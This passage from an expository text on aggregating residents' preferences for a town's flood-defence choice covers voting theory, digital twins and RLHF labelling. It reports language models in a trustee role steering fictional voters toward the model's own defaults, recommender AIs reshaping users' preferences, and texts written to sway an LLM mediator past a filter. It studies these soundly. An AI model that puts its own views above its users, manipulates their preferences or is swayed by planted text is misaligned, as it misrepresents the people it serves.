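The town has only three options and can pick only one. Suppose it had 20 projects and could carry out any combination of them, which would give $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, possible bundles. If each project's value were independent of the others, a resident could supply 20 numbers and the system could add them up. But a pumping station is worthless without the drains that feed it, and a second footbridge is worth less than the first. Allowing for an interaction between every pair of projects takes 210 numbers per resident. Allowing for every possible interaction takes a number for each bundle, and at ten seconds a bundle, a resident would need four months of answering day and night.

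Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The communication requirements of efficient allocations and supporting prices*, proved that clever questioning doesn't solve this problem in general, even if the system can skip most bundles because they are obviously bad. They studied how to divide $L$ separate items among people who each know only their own valuations, so that the total value is as high as possible. They assumed that everyone answers truthfully and that each question can depend on earlier answers.

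The proof starts from an easier task, in which an oracle already knows the best division and only has to convince an outsider that it is the best. The oracle announces a message, and each person checks it against their own valuations and accepts or rejects it. When a questioning procedure finds the best division, the record of its answers can serve as such a message. So if every convincing message has to be long, every successful procedure has to be long too.

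Nisan and Segal then show that a convincing message must contain prices. For each person, it must include a price for every bundle, and at those prices the person must prefer the bundle proposed for them to any other. When valuations can take any form, a message for two people needs a price for each of the $2^L-1$ bundles of $L$ items, not just one for each item. That is as much information as one person's complete preferences, and with 30 items it is more than a billion prices.

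Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much. Guaranteeing a better result than giving all the items to one person requires communication that grows exponentially with the number of items, $L$. Much less is needed if preferences are known in advance to be simple. If the items are identical, so that people care only about how many they get, the communication needed for a close approximation grows only with the logarithm of $L$. If the items are substitutes for one another in a strict sense, one price per item is enough. These exceptions are narrow. Under the slightly looser assumption that each extra item adds less value than the one before, finding the exact best division again requires exponential communication.

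These bounds apply to private items, but the town's drains are shared. *The communication requirements of social choice rules and supporting budget sets* (Segal, 2007) covers collective choice more generally. For a large class of rules, the least informative message that can verify a choice includes a set of alternatives for each person, who confirms that they prefer none of them to the proposed option. How much the message must contain depends on the rule and on the preferences people might have.

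Faster computers don't remove the difficulty, because the limit is how much people can communicate. Nisan and Segal trace the idea to Hayek, who argued that local knowledge is too vast to communicate to a central planner. A system that handles 20 projects by asking for 210 numbers relies on the assumption that no three projects interact. The council can test this assumption by showing a few residents complete bundles of projects and comparing their choices with the ones their numbers imply.

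### Watching

Observing behaviour takes none of residents' time, although privacy law restricts it. Economists have long treated choices as evidence of preferences, and a system could look at insurance policies, house prices and who buys sandbags. But a choice depends on what the person believes and how well they reason, as well as on what they want.

Suppose a harbour resident behaves as though the wall were worth 4. They might value it at 8 in a storm surge and correctly put the probability of a surge at 0.5. Or they might value it at 20, as in the town's table, and wrongly put the probability at 0.2. Both accounts predict the same behaviour, since 8 × 0.5 and 20 × 0.2 both equal 4. If everyone at the harbour behaved this way, a system that accepted the first account would give the wall a total of 1,120, while one that accepted the second would correct the probability to 0.5 and give it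 2,320.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They divide a person into a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into actions and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, $\pi$, and looks for a pair that satisfies

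$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any reward function, some planner maps it to the person's policy $\pi$, because a planner can ignore what the person wants and always output $\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation can't help.

Scientists usually choose among competing explanations by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and they find that preferring the simplest makes the problem worse because it favours absurd explanations. Any explanation has to reproduce the person's behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum. The person might want nothing and act from habit, be perfectly rational and want to do exactly what they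 do at every moment, or want the opposite and choose the worst action every time. A realistic account, with ordinary wants and biases, takes a longer program. Reversing both the person's wants and the way they act on them also gives another explanation of about the same length, in which the harbour resident wants a flooded kitchen but keeps acting in ways that prevent it.

The argument has an acknowledged gap. A program's length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the realistic account is the shortest. The main results are therefore stated for "reasonable" languages, a term nobody has managed to define precisely. This seems a minor weakness, because a language built to favour one theory of human nature would already contain the assumption the observer hoped to avoid.

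An observer can still make progress by adding assumptions about how people go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge one another irrational and often agree, so they must share some of these assumptions. The most common assumption in machine learning is that people choose better options more often but make random mistakes. It misleads when mistakes are systematic, as when a whole district underestimates the danger from the sea. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer to assume that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. A habit may then be a way to save the effort of planning, and choices made after long thought are better evidence of a person's values than hasty ones. They suggest that this may avoid the problem that defeats a preference for simplicity. But it is still an assumption about what counts as a mistake, and the data can't confirm it.

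A council would struggle to catch this kind of error, because people usually test a model by checking whether it predicts behaviour, and the two accounts of the harbour resident predict it equally well. To tell the accounts apart, someone has to ask residents how likely they think a surge is.

### Deliberating

In a citizens' assembly, randomly selected people hear from experts and from one another before making recommendations. Countries have used assemblies on abortion, electoral reform and climate policy. Fulay and colleagues discuss a proposal for assemblies of about 150 investors to draw up guidelines for fund managers. Assemblies are meant to find out what people want once they have learned about the subject, which a survey of busy people can't do. For example, a hill resident might learn that the road to the hospital floods whenever the valley does, and decide that drains are worth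 more than £100.

An assembly takes up its members' time, and people willing to give it may differ from those who decline. Fulay and colleagues also mention the risk that powerful interests capture an assembly. Most people don't take part, so their particular concerns may go unheard. An assembly is also a poor way to measure what residents want. If 150 residents attended in proportion to the districts' populations, 30 would come from the harbour, and estimating the harbour's total from their answers would leave a typical error of about 146. Even that figure assumes that the members answer independently, and people who have just spent several weekends persuading one another don't.

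If the rest of the town rejects the assembly's recommendation, the members may have been unrepresentative, or everyone else may lack the information that changed the members' minds. The council could learn more by giving a second assembly the same evidence. If that assembly reached the opposite conclusion, the first result probably depended on who the members were.

### Predicting with digital twins

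A digital twin is a language model set up to answer as a particular person would. Once it exists, asking it a million questions takes very little effort, so it seems to solve the problem of the 20 projects. It fills in answers the person never gave, so its value depends on how accurate those answers are.

Gudiño-Rosero's Brazilian experiment, first published with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo in 2024, tested this on the 67 policies. The researchers trained six language models on the choices of half the participants, labelled with details such as age, education and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from the same kinds of details. The best model, Llama 2 7B, got 76.68% right, compared with 50% for guessing. The models were more accurate in 21 of 24 comparisons with a simple rule that assumes left-wing participants always prefer Lula's proposals and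 conservatives always prefer Bolsonaro's. They also correctly predicted 65% to 77% of choices between two proposals from the same candidate, which the rule can't predict.

Predictions for the whole group improved more. Data from a random 5% of the participants, about 13 people, reproduced only around 30% of the variation in how popular the policies were. Adding a model's predictions for a fifth of the remaining participants raised this to about 75%. With a 25% sample, the gain was 7 to 10 percentage points, so models helped more when there was less real data.

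A model can predict people's preferences with 77% accuracy and still be wrong about most of the people it places in a minority. In the town, 200 residents prefer the wall to drains and 800 prefer drains. If the model gets each person right 77% of the time and its errors are random, it will correctly predict that most residents prefer drains. But it will also predict 338 supporters for the wall, and 184 of them will actually prefer drains.

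The twins in Brazil were based on only a few general facts about each person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues based theirs on transcripts of two-hour interviews with 1,052 people. According to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026), these twins reproduced participants' answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. The comparison is fair because a twin can't be expected to be more consistent than the person it simulates, but it makes the 85% a ratio. If people repeated 80% of their answers, the twins would have matched 68%.

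The largest test since then was much less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) created a twin of each person by giving GPT-4.1 all of that person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, finances and views. The people and their twins then answered the questions in 19 new studies, which covered 164 outcomes such as attitudes to hiring by algorithm. Accuracy was measured as one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the answer scale.

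| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Correlation with the real person |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The 500 answers hardly improved the twins' accuracy over 14 demographic facts, and the difference was not statistically significant. They did help the twins rank people, for example by how much they favoured a proposal, but the correlation was weak, at about 0.2. Peng and colleagues attribute part of the contrast with the 2024 result to how each study calculated correlation. Park's team calculated it across questions for each person, so a twin could score well by predicting that most people like one thing more than another. Peng's team calculated it across people for each question, which tests whether the twins can predict who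 likes something more than others do. A central decision-maker needs to predict these differences between people to tell one resident's stake from another's.

The twins' averages were also off, by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. Peng and colleagues calculate that this is about as accurate as asking ten people. If the same held at the harbour, where the standard deviation is 4, an estimate of the district's total from twins of all 200 residents would be off by about 280, compared with a typical error of about 180 for a survey of 20 residents. The team also tried other models, including the newer GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation from any version was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness turned off.

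Twins' answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. If a system's estimates for every resident lay halfway between the truth and the town's average, the totals would stay at 2,320 for the wall and 2,480 for drains, so nobody adding them up would notice. But if the council gave harbour residents a weight of 1.2, the true figures would favour the wall by 2,720 to 2,560, while the estimates would favour drains by 2,570 to 2,566. The weight would have too little effect on the wall's total because the estimates halve the difference between harbour residents and the town's average.

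Accuracy also varied between groups. In Brazil, all six models predicted liberals better than conservatives and centrists, and graduates better than non-graduates, even after the researchers balanced the groups in training. Peng and colleagues found their twins more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Using 500 answers per person did not remove this kind of bias, although Fulay and colleagues had cited Park's team as evidence that richer personal information reduces it. If the harbour is the poorest district, the system will be least accurate about its residents, who have the most to lose.

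As of 2026, there is better evidence that AI can predict the opinions of groups than those of individuals. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) compares a small specialised system with Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 and with a statistical model based on demographics. On types of opinion survey included in its training, the specialised system correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 82.9% and 80.9% for the two Claude models and 76.8% for the statistical model. On new questions, 4.7% of answers would have to move for its prediction to match the real distribution, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for the Claude models, which did better. These are the developers' own figures. They suggest that a current model can predict fairly well how opinion in a population divides, which is useful for checking a survey, but they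 don't show that it can predict what any one resident wants.

The council can't find such errors by studying the twins, because a wrong answer reads as fluently as a right one. It has to ask some real residents the same questions, including enough people from each district, and withhold their answers from the system until it has made its predictions. This brings back much of the cost the twins were supposed to save.

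### Delegates and trustees

All these tests measure how well a twin matches what the person says. Some designers want an AI to act on what would be good for the person instead. Political theorists describe the same choice for elected representatives. A delegate votes as the constituents would, while a trustee uses independent judgement about their interests. Edmund Burke told the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would act as a trustee does.

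Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two roles in four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and a version of Claude Sonnet. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans. As a delegate, a model predicted how each would vote on a policy. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes or no vote would be for that person in each of six five-year periods, and the researchers combined the estimates as

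$$U(\alpha)=\sum_{t=0}^{5}\alpha^t u_t.$$

Here $u_t$ is the estimated benefit in period $t$. When $\alpha$ is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present, and when $\alpha$ is small, the present counts far more. The vote went to the option with the higher total. A second version weighed one short-term score against one long-term score.

On topics where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, trustees usually moved towards the experts' view. Support for limiting emissions rose from about 75% under delegates to nearly 100% under trustees. On contested topics, trustees moved towards the model's default, meaning the position it took when it had no voter to represent. GPT-4o's votes matched its default 63% of the time as a delegate and 83% as a trustee. The shift was greater for Republican and lower-income profiles. Among Republican profiles, agreement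 with the models' defaults on contested policies rose from 19% to 62%, while among Democrats it fell slightly, from 92% to 86%. For profiles earning under $50,000 it rose from 54% to 76%, and for those earning over $100,000 it rose from 73% to 78%.

The voters were fictional, so the experiment can't show whether the delegates predicted anyone correctly or whether the trustees served anyone's interests, but it does show that a model's own opinions can affect a decision while being presented as someone's long-term good. In the town, even a small effect of this kind could change the result. If a trustee system decided that hill residents would eventually be glad of a safe harbour, and recorded the wall as worth £50 to each of them instead of nothing, the wall's total would rise by 240 and it would win. The council can check a delegate's figure by asking the resident, but if the resident disagrees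 with a trustee's figure, the system can reply that the resident hasn't thought about it for long enough.

### Unfinished preferences

Sometimes a person has no settled preference to learn. A harbour resident may want the wall because it protects the house, dislike it because it blocks the slipway their family has used for generations, and not know how to weigh the two. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a preferential gap, in which someone neither prefers one of two options nor considers them equally good. They cite experiments that found such gaps in people. Adding £10 to one option helps to tell a gap from a tie. Someone who considered the options equally good would then choose the one with the £10, but someone with a gap usually remains undecided.

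If a system requires an exact number, people will give one even when they have no exact value in mind, and the system won't be able to tell that number from any other. It could record a range instead. If every harbour resident could say only that the wall was worth between 8 and 12, the wall's total would lie between 1,920 and 2,720, a range that includes the 2,480 for drains. The council would then know that the residents' preferences didn't settle the question. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues go further and propose modelling how people reach a preference. In their scheme, a person judges each option by separate values, such as safety and tradition, then weighs those judgements against one another where possible before deciding. They think a system needs to know these reasons to predict what someone would want in a new situation, such as a design for the wall that leaves the slipway open.

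People who are still making up their minds are also easier to influence. An AI that interviews a thousand residents can't avoid influencing some of them, because it chooses the examples and the order of the options and answers questions about drains. If its conversations raised the value that each hill resident placed on the wall by £34, the wall would win, even though every resident had reported honestly.

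### Preferences that the AI changes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. In the standard model of an AI agent, one fixed reward function scores every outcome. In the paper's model, the reward function, $R_\theta$, varies with the person's state of mind, $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The agent's actions can change $\theta$, and the same action can be good by one $R_\theta$ and bad by another. If no course of action is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the model alone doesn't determine what the agent should do.

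Their main example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. At first he hates them and would score the experience at −100. Once he believes them, he scores each further one at +100. A system that adds up Bob's reactions as he has them loses 100 on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so over more than two steps it scores highest by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have an objective of this form.

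If the system instead served the preferences Bob had at the start, and he already believed the theories, it would keep him believing them and pull him back whenever he began to doubt. This rule can also push people away from the preferences it was supposed to protect. In another example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition makes him a poet and keeps him one, leaving him permanently miserable. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules.

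| Rule | Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those the person has at each moment | Often rewards changing them |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial | Those the person started with | Can lock them in |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people to improve them |
| Constrained real-time | Those at each moment, provided the AI leaves their development unchanged | May rule out almost any action |
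| Myopic | Those at the present step only | Still rewards clickbait, and limits what the AI can do |
| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every set the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

The last rule lets the AI act only if the result scores at least as high as doing nothing under every one of these possible reward functions. Bob's system would fail this test, since his original self objects. But whenever a person's possible selves disagree sharply, only inaction passes. Making the system more short-sighted rules out plans that need time to change someone's mind, but it also hides long-term harms, such as the trust that a site loses by serving clickbait, so it isn't a reliable solution either. Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no straightforward solution, but are cautiously optimistic because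 people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count.

Each way of collecting preferences in the town tends to apply one of these rules. A digital twin made from last year's interview applies last year's preferences, so a resident who has since changed their mind has to get the twin updated. A system that measures satisfaction after the drains are built uses final preferences, so it can score well by persuading residents to like what they got, and a satisfaction survey can't show whether it did that or the drains improved their lives. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI with broad tasks should not aim at preferences at all, but should instead meet agreed standards for its role, such as those of a good assistant.

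Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's reward function would have developed if the AI had done nothing. The town could estimate this by randomly assigning residents to either talk with the system or fill out a plain paper form. If the average value the two groups place on the wall differs by more than chance would explain, the conversations have changed people's answers. Someone would still have to read the transcripts to judge whether residents had learned how a sea wall works or had given in to pressure.

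## When people gain by misreporting

Some residents may know what they want and lie to get it. With honest reports, drains lead the wall by 160. A harbour resident who values the wall at 10 can report 171, which lifts the wall's total to 2,481, one more than drains. The town then builds the wall. The resident gains 8, because the wall is worth 10 to them and drains only 2, but the town as a whole loses 160. A councillor who repeats the calculation will find no error, because the false figure was added correctly.

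A rule is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever everyone else reports. Adding up reported figures with no limit on their size fails this test badly, and most other rules fail it too.

### Why almost every rule rewards some lie

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters that applies to the town. Suppose one delegate from each district casts a vote, and the refund wins any tie. If all three vote honestly, each option gets one vote and the refund wins. That is the worst result for the harbour's delegate, who can make drains win by voting for them instead.

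The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that a better ballot can't remove the problem. It applies when there are at least three options, people may rank them in any order, and the rule always picks a single winner without using chance. Every such rule has at least one of these defects:

- one particular person's favourite always wins
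- some option can never win, however people vote
- in some situation, somebody gains by misreporting

The reason is easiest to see with two voters, Ann and Ben. Once Ann has voted, Ben has a menu of outcomes he can still bring about with his ballot. Under a strategyproof rule, an honest Ben must get his favourite item on the menu, because otherwise he could get it by lying. Ann's first choice is always on the menu, because any option that both voters rank first must win.

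Now suppose that whenever Ann puts the wall first, Ben's menu contains the wall and drains but not the refund. Ann might rank the refund second and drains last, while Ben ranks the refund first and drains second. Ben then gets drains, Ann's worst outcome. If Ann had claimed the refund was her favourite, both ballots would have put it first and it would have won, which she prefers to drains. A menu with some but not all of the options therefore gives Ann a reason to lie.

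That leaves only two possible menus, Ann's first choice alone or the complete list. A similar argument shows that Ben must get the same kind of menu however Ann votes. Ann is a dictator if that menu is always her first choice alone, and Ben is if it is always the complete list. The proof extends to any number of voters, but it needs at least three options, because a plain majority vote between two is strategyproof.

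Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a broader result about any procedure in which people's actions determine the outcome with no element of chance. Unless the procedure is trivial, it can't guarantee everyone a course of action that is best whatever the others do. The problem therefore remains if the procedure asks for numbers instead of rankings, or observes people's behaviour instead of asking them.

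Conitzer and Walsh list several harms of misreporting. A popular option can lose because people expect it to lose and abandon it. Well-informed voters gain at the expense of the rest, and everyone wastes effort on tactics. Nobody can tell afterwards how popular the losing options were. This last harm matters most for accountability, because a council can't compare a decision with preferences that people never reported.

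Gibbard later extended the theorem to rules that use chance. A strategyproof rule of this kind must be a lottery over rules in which only one person's ballot counts and rules in which only two options can win. The town could draw a resident at random and follow that person's first choice, a rule known as random dictatorship. Nobody would gain by lying, but the refund would have a 48% chance of winning, and the expected total would be 1,872, about a quarter below the total for drains. A majority vote between two randomly chosen options would do better, with an expected total of 2,080. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* uses random dictatorship as its main example of a strategyproof way to combine preferences for an AI system. If the harbour flooded after such a draw, the council could defend the method but could give no reason for the particular choice.

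### Caps and medians

The simplest remedy is to cap what anyone can report. With a cap of 20, a harbour resident can raise their figure for the wall from 10 to 20 and lower their figure for drains from 2 to 0. That narrows the gap by 12, so 14 such residents would have to do this to change the decision.

Every resident still has a reason to exaggerate. If they all gave their favourite 20 and everything else 0, the sum would count only first choices and the refund would win. A cap can also hide real differences. A cap of 10 would stop harbour residents from overstating the wall's value. But if the town learned that a surge was certain, the wall would be worth 20 to each of them. The system would still count it as 10, so the wall would total 2,320 instead of 4,320 and the system would choose drains. To set the cap well, the council has to know roughly how much people have at stake, which is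 what it was trying to find out.

A median limits false reports without needing a cap. Conitzer and Walsh describe a case in which it is fully strategyproof. The options must lie along a line, and each person must like an option less the further it is from their favourite. The town meets this condition if the order is wall, drains, refund. If residents line up by first choice, the first 200 want the wall, the next 320 want drains and the last 480 want the refund. The people in the middle want drains, so drains win. Harbour residents, who want the wall, are at one end of the line, so a false first choice could only move the result away from the wall. Even if all 200 of them acted together, they couldn't do better than by telling the truth.

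The median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If a surge were certain, the same people would be in the middle of the line and the town would still lay drains, leaving it 1,840 worse off than if it had built the wall. The guarantee also depends on everyone's preferences fitting the line, which isn't true of a harbour resident who wants the wall first but would rather have the refund than drains. Conitzer and Walsh point out that rejecting such ballots would only force people to misreport.

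The system could instead use the median report within each district and multiply it by the number of residents. One report of 171 would then change nothing. But suppose the valley's average of 5 for drains came from 100 residents with cellars who valued them at 16 and 220 without cellars who valued them at 0. The valley's median would be 0, the total for drains would fall to 880, and the town would build the wall even though nobody had lied.

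### Charging for the difference a report makes

The Clarke pivot payment, named after the economist Edward Clarke, keeps the sum and charges people whose reports change the decision. The system first works out which option would have won without a given person. That person then pays whatever everyone else loses by the change. If $r_j(a)$ is what person $j$ reports for option $a$, and $a^*$ is the option the system chooses, person $i$ pays

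$$t_i=\max_a\sum_{j\neq i}r_j(a)-\sum_{j\neq i}r_j(a^*).$$

Without the resident who reported 171, drains score 2,478 and the wall scores 2,310. The resident therefore pays the difference of 168, or £16,800, to gain 8, or £800. If everyone is honest, no single resident changes the decision and nobody pays.

The first term in the formula doesn't depend on what person $i$ reports, so after paying, they are left with their own benefit plus everyone else's reported benefit, minus an amount their report can't change. They do best when the system maximises the sum of those benefits, and an honest report makes it do so. Gibbard's theorem doesn't rule this out because the theorem allows people to have any preferences, while the payment relies on people valuing money in a known way, which restricts their preferences.

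The town has to be able to collect £16,800 from someone who may not have it. It also can't return the money to residents however it likes, since a refund that depended on their reports would change what they gained by lying.

Collusion is a more serious weakness. If all 200 harbour residents report 11 instead of 10, the wall scores 2,520 and wins by 40. It would still win if any one of them were left out, so nobody pays, and each gains £800. If reports are unlimited, two neighbours can get the wall for free by each reporting 179. Neither pays, because the other's false report would be enough for the wall to win. With a cap of 20, at least 15 residents would have to conspire to do this, so the payment works better with a cap.

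| Rule | One harbour resident reports 171 | All 200 report 11 | Surge certain, everyone honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Wall | Wall | Wall |
| Sum with reports capped at 10 | Drains | Drains | Drains |
| First choice of the median resident | Drains | Drains | Drains |
| Sum with the Clarke payment | Wall, and the resident pays 168 | Wall, and nobody pays | Wall |

Drains are the best choice in the first two columns of results, and the wall is the best choice in the third, so no rule in the table gets all three right.

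People also have to understand that telling the truth is their best strategy. Laboratory subjects under the Clarke payment have told the truth less than half the time. Mori and Kawagoe (2001) suggest that this is because, in any given situation, some false reports do as well as the truth, which makes it hard to see why the truth is best. In the town, a harbour resident who expects everyone else to be honest could report anything from 0 to 169 for the wall and get the same result at no charge. *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006) describes a related problem with many strategyproof rules, which also have stable outcomes where people lie and nobody has a reason to stop. The two neighbours' lies are an example, since neither would gain by going back to reporting 10.

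### When a false demonstration is expensive

People can lie on a form without losing anything, but they may have to give something up to deceive an AI that learns from their actions. In an assistance game, a robot helps a person and learns what they want by watching them. The two share a goal, so the person has good reason to be clear. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to several people. The robot tries to maximise the sum of their utilities, but each person cares only about their own and may gain by misleading the robot.

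In a later paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) looked at situations in which people's demonstrations also affect their own lives. Each person $i$ chooses actions $\tau_i$ to maximise

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i)+\mathbb{E}\,R_i(g(\tau_i,\tau_{-i})),$$

where $R_i$ is the person's reward and $g$ turns everyone's actions into the robot's. The number $\beta$ measures how much the direct results of a person's own actions matter compared with what the robot does later. If rewards are whole numbers no larger than $M$, and $\beta$ is greater than $M$, nobody gains by lying under any rule the robot might use. A false demonstration sacrifices at least one unit of reward, worth $\beta$, and the robot can't give back more than $M$.

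Suppose the town's system judges how much harbour residents want protection by what they spend on flood doors. Getting the wall instead of drains is worth £800 to each of them, so none of them would spend more than £800 on doors they didn't want, even if the spending were certain to change the decision.

Smaller losses from misreporting also discourage it. Fickinger and colleagues studied a first-choice vote with three voters and three options. When votes had no direct consequences, a third of the possible sets of utilities gave a voter a reason to vote strategically. When the direct consequences counted as much as the result, the share fell to a ninth.

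Their earlier paper showed that repeated demonstrations also discourage lying. Suppose a person makes $T$ choices and lives with the result of each before the robot makes one choice for everyone. If $R^*$ is the value of the person's favourite option and $\Delta$ is how much better it is than the next best, being honest only a fraction $q$ of the time costs at least $(1-q)T\Delta$. The robot's single choice can't be worth more than $R^*$, so the deception can't pay if

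$$T>\frac{R^*}{(1-q)\Delta}.$$

For a harbour resident with $R^*=10$ and $\Delta=8$, 13 trials are enough to make anything less than 90% honesty a losing strategy. The calculation assumes that the final choice matters no more than one trial. A sea wall lasts for decades and nobody can try one out for a week, so this method suits small, repeated decisions much better than a flood budget.

Demonstrations also reveal only a person's favourite option, which may not be enough to find the best choice for the group. Fickinger and colleagues give the example of two people whose utilities for three options are (0.6, 0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4, 0.6). The middle option has the highest total, but neither person would demonstrate it. They partly solve this by having the robot reward people only for options they haven't already chosen, so that people demonstrate their options in order of preference. In the flood-door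 example, wealth also distorts the result, because richer residents can buy more doors.

Fickinger and colleagues give the real-world example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Within a day, pranksters had taught it to make racist remarks. The researchers argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had read people's work accounts, where offensive posts have consequences for the sender. That is plausible, but they tested their method only in a simple simulation.

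### Strategyproof learning from feedback

The people who compare a language model's answers usually face no such penalty for misreporting. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats these labellers as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their choices. Standard RLHF implicitly uses a Borda count, so a labeller can lower a rival answer's score by marking it below answers they like even less.

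*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models this problem mathematically. Each of $k$ labellers scores answers by a private weighted sum of known features, such as length or politeness, but can compare answers as if those weights were different. The paper shows that, under an existing method that maximises average welfare, one strategic labeller can in the worst case reduce that welfare from nearly the maximum to nearly zero. This labeller disagrees with everyone else and claims a strong preference about a feature that nobody, including the labeller, cares about.

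They also proved that, in the worst case, a strategyproof method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible welfare, however much data it has. Any such method can be treated as a voting rule, so by the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem it must either follow one labeller or choose between two fixed options. Suppose it follows one labeller, who values option A at 1 and option B at just under 1, while the other $k-1$ labellers value A at 0 and B at 1. The method picks A, which gives average welfare of $1/k$, although B would have given almost 1.

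For the town, $k$ is 1,000, but the actual loss would be much smaller. Even a dictator from the hill would choose the refund, which gives just over half of the best possible total. The theorem rules out a guarantee that holds for every possible group, but we can learn little from it about how much a typical group would lose.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose a method that is approximately strategyproof. It estimates each labeller's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then scores every possible policy by the worst result consistent with those margins and picks the policy with the best score. What a labeller can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of $n$, the number of comparisons each person makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. With $d$ features, and leaving out constants, logarithms and a factor for how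 well the data cover the best policy, the welfare lost is at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

The first part of the loss comes from using a median instead of an average, and it shrinks as more people take part. The second part comes from errors in estimating each person's weights, and it grows in proportion to the number of people, $k$. Going from one person to 1,000 multiplies the second part by 1,000, and each person would have to make a million times as many comparisons to offset that. The true loss may be much smaller, because the lower bound on the loss of any method doesn't include the factor of $k$.

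The method's assumptions fit the town badly. It assumes that each feature can be set independently, but money the town spends on a wall can't also buy drains. The comparisons must cover the best policy and every policy that a lie might lead to. The median must also be close to the average, but the wall's average value across the town is 2.32 and its median is 1. If a surge were certain, the average would rise to 4.32 and the median would stay the same. Using medians limits the effect of falsely claiming an extreme stake, but it also discounts a minority who honestly report extreme stakes.

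Other researchers have designed payments for labellers along the lines of Clarke's. Kleine Buening and colleagues consider such payments often impractical.

### Text that sways a mediator

A language-model mediator reads opinions that the members of a group have written in their own words and drafts a statement that most of them should be able to accept. Participants can try to influence the model through how they word their contributions, without misstating any number. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) warns that people may learn to do this with practice, even if they don't understand how the system works. It calls for more deliberate attempts to break such systems, and for designs that encourage sincere contributions.

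Gudiño-Rosero measured the effect with opinions from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. In each test, he replaced one participant's text with one written to sway the mediator, then checked whether the group statement changed its position on the policy. When a small model from 2024 mediated without defences, the statement's position changed in 57.9% of cases. Groups whose views were evenly balanced or unclear, which most need a fair mediator, were the most vulnerable.

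His full defence filters out suspicious texts, reduces each remaining opinion to a position with short reasons, and trains the model to count positions before writing. It lowered the rate to 20.2%. Filtering alone lowered it only to 47.7%, although the filter caught more than 99% of the planted texts. The full defence also changed the statement's position in about 15% of cases when nobody was attacking, so it would sometimes alter a town's honest results. Larger models may do better or worse. Anyone can also study a published filter and look for ways round it.

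### Whether people would bother

Most people may not bother to plan a false report about drains. Almost all the Vanguard investors who could choose a voting policy made no choice at all, which gives this some support. But ordinary voters do misreport when the tactic is obvious. Under first-past-the-post, people who prefer a small party often vote for a larger one to avoid wasting their vote. Conitzer and Walsh note that this may do little harm, since a runoff between the top two candidates might have produced the same winner. Tactical voting could also defeat a candidate whom most people like but nobody expects to win.

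Researchers have also hoped that successful lies would be too hard to work out. Conitzer and Walsh trace this idea to a 1989 paper, which also gave a quick way to find such a lie under many voting rules. For some rules, including the single transferable vote, the problem is hard in the worst case. Fickinger and colleagues found that in their simulation a computer could quickly work out how to mislead a robot that learned from demonstrations. A resident could leave the calculation to an AI assistant.

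Low participation also gives each lie more weight. When a survey covers 20 of the 200 harbour residents, each answer stands for ten people. One respondent who says 27 instead of 10 adds 170 to the wall's total and changes the decision.

The result depends more on where people misreport than on how many do. If a tenth of the residents in every district doubled the figure for their favourite option, the wall would score 2,520 and drains 2,640, so the town would still lay drains. If only a tenth of harbour residents did so, the wall would win by 40. Those 20 people would have the same effect as all 200 harbour residents reporting 11. A harbour residents' association could organise them at a single meeting.

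## Learning the state of the world

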